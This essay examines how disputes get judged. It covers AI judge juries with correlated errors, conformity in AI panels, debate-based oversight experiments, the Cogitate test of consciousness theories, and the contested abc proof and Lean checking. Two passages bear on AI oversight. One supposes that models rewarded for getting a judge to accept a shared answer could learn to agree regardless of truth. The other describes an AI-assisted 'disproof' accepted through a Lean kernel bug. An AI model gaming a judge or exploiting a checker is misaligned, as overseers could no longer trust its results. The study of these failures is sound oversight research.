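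The theorem also needs the judges' mistakes to be independent, which is a serious problem for AI juries. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

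*k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The jury was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Choosing models from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families did not achieve this when all the judges had the same prompt.

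Some of these shared errors may reflect a shared standard. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human readers. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and about half of their wrong answers on those pairs were "contradiction". The models seem to have a lower threshold than people for calling two sentences contradictory. If so, a vote among them would make their shared standard look like a consensus.

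Another danger is that AI judges in the minority give way when the judges discuss a debate. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, one of which held the opposite general belief from the other two. After the judges read and discussed the debate, those whose answer was in the minority changed it 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panels had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panels became less accurate.

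Minority judges sometimes gave way even when they were right. In the three-judge panels, those given the true belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those given the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The team suggests that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges may have held the false beliefs more firmly. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges abandoned correct answers less often than they adopted them, at 18.7% and 25.8% with three judges and 11.1% and 27.8% with seven. The difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only with seven judges. The team varied models and personas together, so it isn't known which made the difference.

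Suppose the museum appoints a jury from rival schools, two connoisseurs and a chemist, to judge the portrait. The connoisseurs would win a vote. If the jury discusses the case, the chemist may also come to agree with the connoisseurs, and the trustees would then never learn that the jury had been divided.

### Questions without a right answer

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used questions that have no answer key, including moral dilemmas and matters of opinion such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. To find out which side each of four models leaned towards, the researchers asked every question five times and then asked it again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers. The models then debated each other, sometimes arguing for the side they leaned towards and sometimes against it.

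All four models won more often when they argued for their own leaning. The paper takes this as support for the premise of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since a model arguing against its leaning is in a sense lying. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had leanings too. When both debaters in a pair argued each side in turn, the judge ruled 24 times on every question. On average, 84.5% of the rulings on a question went to the same side, whichever model defended it. If the judge and the debaters leaned the same way, as models trained on similar text probably would, a debater arguing for its own leaning was usually also arguing for the judge's, so it could win more often without being any better at arguing for what it believed.

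Argument quality gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's leaning and one against it, without being told which was which. For all four models, it rated the arguments against the model's leaning as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and to attack the opponent more. The paper suggests that arguing for something one doesn't believe takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. Another possible reason is that a debater on the less popular side has more to explain. The judge did not simply reward the better-written argument, and without an answer key, nobody can say whether it was right to prefer the other one.

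### Judges who check for themselves

A judge's belief can also affect how they look for evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and revised their estimates. After researching the question online for about twenty minutes, they gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

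The research did not make participants more accurate than GPT-4, the AI they were checking. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, participants with the list 73%, and those without it 74%, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

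People who weighed evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in the wrong answers, even though it can be reasonable to trust a usually reliable source more after looking for objections and finding none. Recchia and colleagues conclude that participants favoured information that fitted what they already expected. Only 12 of the 48 answers were wrong, so a few unusually misleading questions could have had a large effect.

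Debate might reduce this problem, because one debater has a reason to find whatever the judge would miss. The team did not test a full debate, but in a smaller experiment they gave some people one AI-written argument for each side before those people questioned an AI system. These people were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who saw no arguments and 75% for the AI system alone.

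### Opposed beliefs are not opposed standards

None of these experiments measured what the judges counted as evidence. Rahman and colleagues sorted people by their beliefs about the virus, vaccines and masks, but two people can disagree about masks and both expect a large trial to settle the question. Many of the sceptics may have shared the mainstream judges' standards of evidence in this way. Before the debates they were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general beliefs can't have affected their answers much on most of the claims. One claim, for example, was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, which a sceptic has no particular reason to reject. After the debates, both groups had moved about equally far towards answers taken from scientific journals.

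The mistaken judges in the technology debates were even further from a clash of paradigms, because most of them only lacked a fact. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never flew would learn otherwise from Concorde's flight records, and would have no reason to reject flight records in general.

Scoring judges against an answer key is a problem when people have different standards of evidence. Suppose Alice argues that hydroxychloroquine doesn't help patients and cites trials, while Bob argues that it does and cites doctors who have used it. A judge who trusts doctors' experience over trials rules for Bob. The key comes from journal articles, so the experimenters mark the judge wrong. If the judge switches to Alice, the experimenters record an improvement. The score is the same whether the judge has learned why trials are a better guide or has given in to an authority they still distrust.

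The debaters' sources had a similar problem. Rahman and colleagues gave them a pool of web pages in which factual sources supported the correct answer and misinformation sources supported the incorrect one. A judge who trusted journals and mainstream news could sometimes have found the right answer by checking which sources each debater cited. A sceptic would dispute that way of sorting the sources. There are good reasons to trust the journals on most of these claims, so it is encouraging that sceptics reached 69%. But the experiment can't show that debate settles disputes about whether to trust journals, because the researchers scored answers on the assumption that people should trust them.

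Even on less heated topics, the answer key can depend on a choice of standard. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from sources such as NASA, but no subject experts checked them. One general statement they counted as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A judge who counts small or partial organs would agree, but one who expects a full-sized organ ready for transplant would not.

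The same team explains that experimenters keep to such questions because topics on which people hold strong opinions often have no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy. Questions with an undisputed answer are easy to score, but they usually involve no clash of standards.

### An experiment on standards

A direct test would need an answer that both groups of judges accept, established by a method neither group disputes. For disputes like the one over the museum's portrait, researchers could commission several hundred pictures, some from a well-known living painter and some from skilled imitators, and film every artist at work. Connoisseurs and chemists would both accept the film as proof of who painted what, and nobody would see it until the end of the experiment.

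The researchers would keep the pictures on which brushwork and pigments point to different answers, and balance them so that each kind of evidence is right half the time. Debaters would have to be able to discover why the other kind is misleading. For example, an imitator might have trained in the painter's studio, or the painter might have changed suppliers that year. A good debater could find the reason and explain it to a judge who would normally trust the misleading evidence.

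The judges would be real art dealers and conservation scientists, since a model told to act like a chemist might only imitate one. Before the debates, the researchers would measure each judge's standard of evidence with unrelated cases, such as whether a doctor's impression or a laboratory test should decide a diagnosis. They would also record each judge's first opinion of every picture. These two measurements would separate what a judge believes about a picture from the standard the judge applies, which existing experiments do not do.

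The table gives invented results for fake pictures whose brushwork looks genuine but whose pigments show they are forged. Each percentage is the share of judges who call the picture a fake after the debate.

| Evidence the judge trusts | Judge's first opinion | If debate overcomes both opinions and standards | If debate overcomes only opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushwork | Genuine | 75% | 20% |
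| Brushwork | Fake | 75% | 20% |
| Pigments | Genuine | 75% | 80% |
| Pigments | Fake | 75% | 80% |

In the last column, the judges' verdicts depend almost entirely on their standards and not at all on their first opinions. An experimenter who sorted judges only by first opinion would find that both groups ended at 50%, and might conclude that debate had brought them together.

The researchers should assign judges at random to debate, to consultancy, or to reading the specialists' and laboratory's reports without any argument. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the debate had helped or the judges had just been careful readers. They should also repeat the unrelated cases afterwards to check whether judges have overgeneralized. If a dealer called one picture a fake because its imitator had trained in the painter's studio, that wouldn't be a good reason to distrust brushwork in general.

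This experiment works only because everyone accepts the film. Galileo and Bellarmine had no equivalent, so a result about dealers and chemists might not apply to them. Researchers could roughly estimate how far it applies by recruiting groups whose standards differ by varying amounts and measuring how quickly accuracy falls as the gap widens. When no film exists, the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a test, as some rival theorists of consciousness have tried to do.

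## Two theories of consciousness: agreeing on the tests before the results

Consciousness researchers have no evidence as direct as the film of the artists at work, because nobody can observe another person's experience to check which theory is right. Instead, supporters of two rival theories agreed, before seeing any data, on a set of experiments and on which results would count against each side. Researchers call this adversarial collaboration, and forecasters who disagree about the risks of AI have tried it too.

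### What the two theories try to explain

Global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known defender is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, starts from what consciousness does. The brain processes far more than a person notices, with separate areas analysing shapes, sounds and movements. According to the theory, a piece of information becomes conscious when a widespread network of neurons broadcasts it to all these areas, so that the person can remember it, reason about it or describe it. Dehaene calls the sudden start of the broadcast "ignition". The network relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

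The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. Its supporters start from features that they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and ask what a physical system would need to account for them. They conclude that the system's parts must affect one another so much that any way of dividing it would lose something, and they measure this with a quantity called phi. A camera sensor has millions of light detectors, but none of them affects any other, so cutting the sensor in half wouldn't change how they work, and the sensor as a whole has a phi of zero. Neurons at the back of the brain form a dense grid of connections, which should give them a high phi. Supporters therefore expect consciousness to depend mainly on that region, and predict that people would still see faces if their prefrontal cortex stopped working.

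The theories also differ over what needs explaining. *Whole-Brain Models to Explore Altered States of Consciousness from the Bottom Up* describes a split between functionalists, who accept only behaviour and brain recordings as data, and non-functionalists, who think introspection shows what a theory has to explain. If someone says they are experiencing a certain shade of blue, a functionalist tries to explain how the brain produced that claim, which a non-functionalist thinks leaves out the feeling of blue. Workspace theory is much closer to the functionalist side. A full account of how people notice, remember and report a picture would give workspace theorists most of what they want, but Tononi could reply that it hadn't yet explained any experience.

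### The Cogitate study

The Templeton World Charity Foundation began funding adversarial collaborations on consciousness in 2018, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). In the first, Dehaene, Tononi and others from both sides formed the Cogitate Consortium with researchers who supported neither theory. They published their predictions and their criteria for passing and failing, and only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. These precautions were warranted because support for a theory of consciousness had often depended on which methods its testers chose.

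In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested 256 people using three recording methods. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which locates brain activity well but times it poorly. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and times activity well. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

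Everyone watched a series of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to respond to two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. The letters were then irrelevant to the task but still easy to see, so the team could look for brain activity that accompanies seeing something, whether or not the person has to respond to it.

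| What the team tested | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where recordings reveal what a person sees | Best at the back of the brain, with nothing added by the front: **passed** | Also in the prefrontal cortex: **passed** for the kind of picture, **mostly failed** for its orientation |
| How long the activity lasts | At the back, as long as the picture: **passed** | In the prefrontal cortex, one burst when the picture appears and one when it disappears: **failed** |
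| Which areas act together | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts: **failed** | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly: **failed** on the planned measure, but another measure found it |

The prefrontal cortex did carry some information about what people saw. A computer program using electrode recordings could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy from the back of the brain and about 70% from the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use recordings from the back of the brain to tell which way a face was pointing, but it couldn't do so from electrode recordings or MRI scans of the prefrontal cortex. Magnetoencephalography of the prefrontal cortex gave 35% accuracy, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and that signal may have leaked from elsewhere. People could plainly see which way the faces pointed, so if the prefrontal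 cortex helps broadcast everything a person is conscious of, it should have carried that information too.

The timing results were worse for workspace theory. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded a burst when a picture appeared, but none recorded the predicted pair of bursts. A looser search found one electrode with a pair, and both bursts came too early. The method could detect such pairs, because it found them at ten electrodes in visual areas.

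Integrated information theory passed the timing test on fairly thin evidence. At the back of the brain, 25 of the 657 electrodes recorded activity for as long as the picture was shown, and only 8 of the 53 that responded especially to faces did so. The theory failed the test of which areas act together, because areas at the back were synchronised only briefly. Ferrante and colleagues did not name a winner, and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

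### Duhem's problem

Each side could accept these results and still keep its theory, as a follower of Tycho could have after Bradley's observations. Duhem's own example, from 1906, was Léon Foucault's 1850 experiment on the speed of light. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light should travel faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. A physicist could still have kept the particle theory and changed another assumption behind the prediction, such as how water attracts the particles.

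Workspace theory's prediction of a burst when the picture disappears also depends on several assumptions:

1. Information becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it.
2. The workspace includes the prefrontal cortex.
3. The workspace ignites again whenever the content of consciousness changes.
4. The participants consciously noticed the picture disappear.
5. The electrodes would have detected the burst.

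Since nobody found the burst, at least one of these five claims is false. The fifth is hard to reject, given the ten electrodes in visual areas and the strong prefrontal responses when the pictures appeared. Any of the other four could be false. Ferrante and colleagues warned that either side could move its theory to different brain areas while keeping its mathematical or computational core.

Tononi's side mainly blamed the measurements for its failed prediction. The analysis of synchrony had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Supporters also suggested that the areas might synchronise at lower frequencies than predicted.

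### Lakatos's test

In 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such defences. He thought scientists were often right to protect a theory's central claims (its "hard core") by changing the assumptions around them (its "protective belt"). A change is progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them turn out to be true. If scientists keep making changes that only explain away failures, the research programme is degenerating.

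In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Astronomers looked there and found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by assuming another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could look for the planets.

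Lakatos set no limit on how long scientists may defend a degenerating theory. He thought such a theory could recover, so its supporters could stay with it as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, Lakatos's test can't rule out defending any theory. A judge who has to give a verdict today can at least apply the test to a single defence, by asking what new prediction it makes and whether anyone has checked that prediction.

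### Did people notice the pictures disappear?

In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) gives up the fourth assumption. He thinks people were briefly aware of each picture and then thought about something else, so they never consciously noticed it disappear. They had no reason to notice, since its disappearance didn't matter for the task.

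His condition was already in the protocol that the two sides agreed before the results came in. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) predicts the later burst "if this offset is consciously detected". Still, workspace theorists had agreed that a missing burst in this experiment would count against their theory, and the study's neutral researchers found its absence surprising because a picture giving way to a blank screen is a clear change in what people see.

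Dehaene and three colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Cogitate study, then tested his explanation. When two tasks come very close together, people respond slowly to the second, as if still occupied by the first. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. If a picture occupies the workspace only when it appears, it should slow people's responses to a sound played at that moment, but not to one played as the picture disappears.

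*Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* reports two experiments of this kind. The appearance of a picture reliably slowed responses to the sound, even when the picture was irrelevant and required no response. Its disappearance had a much weaker, less consistent effect that depended on how long the picture had lasted. The prefrontal recordings from the Cogitate study showed a similar pattern over time.

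Dehaene's explanation does fairly well by Lakatos's test. It led to a prediction about response times, which the Cogitate study had not measured, and the experiments could have shown it was wrong. The result was not entirely clean, because there was still a small delay when the picture disappeared. Dehaene suggests that people may have been expecting the disappearance, but that is another assumption that needs testing.

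The explanation also changes the theory more than it first appears to. Ferrante and colleagues describe the original prediction as allowing a person's experience of a picture to continue between the two bursts, while the brain holds the information silently. Dehaene now suggests that the experience may last only about as long as the first burst. Most people would say they saw the picture the whole time it was there. Dehaene calls this an illusion and points out that people often fail to notice large changes in a scene in front of them.

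Tononi's side could accept every response time and still reject this conclusion. The delays show when a picture is occupying some central part of the brain. To infer from them when the person is conscious of the picture, we have to assume that being conscious of something means having it in the workspace, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Integrated information theory's defence has done less well so far. The complaint about too few electrodes is fair, but it leads only to the old prediction that better recordings will find lasting synchrony. The suggestion about lower frequencies partly fits data the team already had, but the synchrony in those data was also brief. Dehaene adds that the theory's success in predicting lasting activity means little, because visual neurons respond to what is in front of the eyes even under general anaesthesia, so almost any theory would predict such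 activity. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues more broadly that the study's main lesson is about measurements, since several theories share the predictions it tested.

### The charge of pseudoscience

The team first announced its results in June 2023. According to The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*, 124 researchers and philosophers published an open letter on 16 September calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, apparently in response to the media coverage. The New York Times (2025) reports that the signatories argued the study hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. They also objected to the theory's implications, such as that plants might be slightly conscious.

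The critics were right that nobody had tested the core of integrated information theory. The study did not measure phi, as Dehaene also complains. But, as Ferrante and colleagues say, it didn't directly test the core of workspace theory either. Tononi's side had also published a prediction that could fail and then accepted that the results had not confirmed it, which people protecting a pseudoscience would usually avoid. The letter did not persuade all of the theory's critics. *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* defends the theory against the letter, although its author had just published a book that discusses the theory's failures at length. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) also examine the charge of pseudoscience in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and look for lessons the field could take from the quarrel.

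Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that the attack revealed a crisis in the dominant paradigm, which explains consciousness by what it does, and that their own "consciousness-first" paradigm was challenging it. They called the dispute "a clash of two paradigms". This description favors their side, which had been accused of pseudoscience, but it fits the disagreement over what needs explaining. It fits the Cogitate results less well, since both sides understood the predictions and accepted the recordings.

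The consortium also planned a second experiment comparing pictures that people notice with ones they miss because their attention is elsewhere, but Cogitate Consortium's *Publications* listed no results from it in September 2026. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out tests in monkeys and mice, with supporters of both theories among the authors. Recording from individual neurons is much easier in animals, which may settle the complaint about electrodes. But animals can't describe what they see, so the two sides will have even more room to disagree about what the recordings show.

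### AI models that look for the crux together

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave AI models a more cooperative way to disagree. Two models first answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, which might be a disputed premise or a step in the reasoning. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. They continue until they agree, for up to five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer. In the standard debates used for comparison, both models had to defend their first answer throughout.

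The questions came from three sets of very hard multiple-choice problems, mostly at graduate level, in subjects such as physics, biology and law. Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. They compared both methods with a judge who answered alone and with a judge who read arguments the two models had written without seeing each other's work. The last row of the table shows how often the stronger model's first answer was right.

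| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Looking for the crux together | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Looking for the crux together clearly beat standard debate on average. But one of the two answers was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin would have scored 50%, slightly better than the judges of the debates. Always choosing the stronger model's first answer would have beaten both methods on average. The new method beat that strategy with only one of the two pairs of models, so it is hard to tell how much it would help with others. Its advantage over debate also disappeared when the team tried stronger judges with the first pair.

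The judge had little influence on the results of the cooperative method. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions in every set, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The average score of 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models agreed on the right answer. On roughly a third of the questions they agreed on a wrong one, and the judge saw no disagreement that might have revealed the error. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps" and say that their method assumes reasonably honest models. They did not use it for training. If developers rewarded models for getting the judge to accept a shared answer, the models might learn to agree quickly whether or not they were right.

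The models also changed their positions far more easily than the consciousness researchers. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in about 86% of its decisions. Switching can work when an answer key exists, because the researchers can count how often it helped. Suppose two models discussed consciousness, and one accepted that response times show when a person is conscious of a picture. Their disagreement would end, but nobody could say whether the models had found the truth or one had adopted the other's paradigm.

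### Agreeing on tests without agreeing on the subject

Dehaene's and Tononi's sides narrowed their dispute, though they still disagreed about which theory was better. They moved from asking whether consciousness depends on the front or the back of the brain to better-defined questions, such as whether people notice a picture disappear and whether recordings with enough electrodes would show areas at the back staying synchronised. Both sides had also written down their predictions beforehand, so neither could later claim to have predicted a result when it hadn't.

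An AI debate could use the same procedure. Suppose Alice defends workspace theory and Bob defends integrated information theory. Before the judge shows them the evidence, each lists predictions and the assumptions behind them. If a prediction fails, the debater may change an assumption but must then offer a new prediction that the opponent accepts as a test. The judge could apply this rule without deciding what consciousness is. Alice would get some credit for the response-time experiments, while Bob would get none yet for his point about the electrodes, though he could still earn it from the animal studies.

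The rule stops working when the debaters agree on what will happen but disagree about what it would mean. Dehaene describes a study of 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. Researchers briefly showed them digits followed by other shapes, which made the digits harder to see. Even when the patients named the digits as accurately as healthy people did, they were less likely to say they had seen them. Alice would take this as evidence that the prefrontal cortex helps produce conscious experience. Bob could say that the patients saw the digits normally and that the damage affected only their ability to judge or report what they saw. Both could have predicted the result, so agreeing on the test beforehand wouldn't have helped settle their dispute.

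The judge could still ask Bob why he trusts people's reports in other experiments but not in this one. If he answered that reports are unreliable whenever the prefrontal cortex is damaged, Alice could ask how anyone could find out if he were wrong.

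## Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture: whether an argument is a proof

Mathematicians agree far more than consciousness researchers do on what settles a question. A theorem needs a proof, an argument in which every step follows from what came before. In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki released four long papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. Specialists still disagree about whether one step in them follows, although both sides accept the standard it has to meet.

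### The abc conjecture

Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed the conjecture in 1985. It concerns two positive whole numbers, a and b, that share no prime factor, and their sum, c. The product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c is called the radical. The radical is usually much larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the radical is 210. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128. Because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, the radical is only 3 × 5 × 2 = 30.

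Infinitely many sums break the pattern, including 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81 and so on through the powers of 9. The conjecture is that only finitely many break it by much. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) states it this way: for every ε above zero, only finitely many sums have a c larger than the radical to the power 1 + ε. The sum 3 + 125 = 128, whose radical is 30, is an exception when ε = 0.4, since 30^1.4 is about 117, but not when ε = 0.5, since 30^1.5 is about 164.

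The abc conjecture would have many consequences, including one for Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is at least 4 and x, y and z share no factor. The radical is at most xyz, which is less than z³. With ε = 0.3, the radical to the power 1.3 is less than z^3.9, and so less than zⁿ. Every such counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would therefore be an exception to abc, which allows only finitely many exceptions for this ε.

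### From the first papers to publication

Mochizuki works at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences. His papers use his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), and few people could follow them. That November, O'Neil argued that abc remained unproved. In her view, an argument is a proof only if it convinces other mathematicians, and the person claiming the proof is responsible for convincing them.

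In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the theory with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then wrote a manuscript, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, objecting to a step in the third paper, where Mochizuki derives an inequality (Corollary 3.12) from a long construction (Theorem 3.11). The rest of the proof of abc depends on that inequality, and they saw no way to derive it. Mochizuki published a point-by-point reply in July, and neither side changed its position.

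According to Mochizuki's *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory*, which he wrote about the affair, a journal accepted the four papers on 5 February 2020. The journal, which published them in 2021, belongs to Mochizuki's own institute, and this made the acceptance less persuasive to sceptics. The American number theorist Kiran Kedlaya recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that efforts to understand the theory had stalled, partly because so many people believed Scholze and Stix had found a basic inconsistency.

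### Two copies of the same numbers

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the theory that makes the objection easier to see. It matches each number in one copy of the whole numbers with its cube in a second copy, so 2 goes with 8, and 4 goes with 64. The matching preserves multiplication, since 2 × 4 = 8 in the first copy and 8 × 64 = 512 in the second, which is 8³. It doesn't preserve addition, because 2 + 4 = 6 in the first copy, and the cube of 6 is 216, but 8 + 64 = 72.

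Let a number's size be how many doublings it takes to reach it from 1. The size of 2 is 1 and the size of 8 is 3, so the matching triples every size. Suppose someone could show that, on a single scale, the tripled size 3h exceeds the original size h by at most some error E. Then 3h ≤ h + E, so h is at most E/2. Mochizuki aims to prove a bound of this kind for a quantity built from a, b and c, with an average of square numbers as the multiplier instead of 3.

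Scholze and Stix asked how to put the sizes in the two copies on one scale. If both copies use the ordinary scale, matching 2 with 8 makes 1 equal to 3. If the second scale converts to the first by dividing by 3, the contradiction disappears, but 3h on the second scale is h on the first, so the comparison puts no limit on h. They thought the copies were interchangeable, so keeping them apart could only hide this choice.

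Mochizuki replies in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTCH)* (2018) that his proof never makes that choice. It places objects from both copies in a common container, which blurs them slightly, and measures them there on one scale. Theorem 3.11 constructs the container, and the construction requires the two copies to keep their separate systems of addition. Scholze and Stix merged the copies before the construction started, so on his account the contradiction they found is in a theory they made themselves.

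### Who had misunderstood whom

Each side could explain the other's position as a failure to understand. Scholze and Stix thought they had grasped the substance of the theory, and that Mochizuki had failed in a week to explain why their simplifications were not allowed. Mochizuki replied that he had explained it many times, and that they had learned many technical details of his constructions without seeing what the constructions were for. He also complained, fairly, that their manuscript never discusses the container. They had written that they were certain the problem would remain "even with all subtleties restored", which is a prediction about the full theory rather than a proof.

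Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, illustrates his complaint with arithmetic. If someone decides that 2 and 3 are the same number, then 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 1 + 3 = 3. This shows that merging things can create a contradiction, but not that merging was wrong in this case. 2 and 3 behave differently, whereas the objects that Scholze and Stix merged are exact copies, which mathematicians merge all the time without harm. Someone who says that this merger does harm should be able to point to the line of the proof where it does.

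The two sides also disagreed about who had to prove what. O'Neil's rule puts the burden of proof on Mochizuki. Mochizuki argues that Scholze and Stix must prove their claim that their simplified version bears on his theory. He quotes a European code of practice under which mathematicians should not announce results without being able to supply the details.

Kirti Joshi, a number theorist at the University of Arizona, took a position between the two sides. He argued that the distinct copies exist, so Scholze and Stix were wrong to merge them, but that Mochizuki had not properly established this and his proof was therefore incomplete. Joshi then developed his own construction and, in 2024, offered a proof of abc based on it. Scholze and Mochizuki both rejected it, and Mochizuki compared the preprints to a chatbot's hallucinations. A judge who favored a compromise like Joshi's would therefore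 have had neither side's agreement.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own programming language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The user writes definitions, states a theorem and gives the steps. A small part of Lean called the kernel then tests whether each step follows. The user can't skip a step by calling it obvious. If they can't yet prove something, they can type "sorry" in place of the proof and carry on, but Lean keeps track of the gap.

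The kernel can contain mistakes. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that someone published in July 2026 and Lean accepted. The code exploited an error in the kernel. It also passed an old version of a second, independent checker because of an unrelated error there. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour after a researcher reduced the exploit to a short example, whereas mathematicians have been arguing over Corollary 3.12 for years.

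A more common danger is that Lean checks a different theorem from the one people think it has checked. Suppose someone formalising abc forgets that the radical uses each prime only once. The "radical" is then the whole product a × b × c, which c can never exceed, so the theorem has no exceptions and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, therefore recommends testing AI-written code before trusting it. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% with some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

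### How much can now be formalised

Until recently, the labour involved was a good reason not to formalise a theory like Mochizuki's in Lean. In 2025 he estimated that formalising the construction in Theorem 3.11 could take several years. AI has since changed this. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and Anthropic says that the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the result was about 100,000 lines for every page of the original proof. A team of people using another proof assistant took six years, finishing in 2012, to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups whose 1963 proof runs to about 255 pages.

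Both projects began from arguments that specialists had accepted for decades. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that the Fermat proof followed a well-known exposition from 1995. When the people or agents doing the work needed to know what a step meant, somebody had already written an explanation. Readers of Corollary 3.12 say such an explanation is missing, and more computing power may not supply it.

Formalisation can also let people believe a theorem without understanding its proof. When AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Garud (2026), in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*, reported that it would fill more than 250,000 pages and that its own author did not yet fully understand it. The maintainers of Lean and its library verified it within days, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. By contrast,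 several specialists say they fully understand IUT, but most of their colleagues still don't believe it.

### Putting the disputed step into Lean

Both sides have shown that they trust Lean. In 2020 Scholze challenged its users to check a difficult theorem of his own, and they had done so by July 2022. In 2025 Mochizuki called formalisation the best and perhaps the only technology for freeing mathematical truth from social and political pressure.

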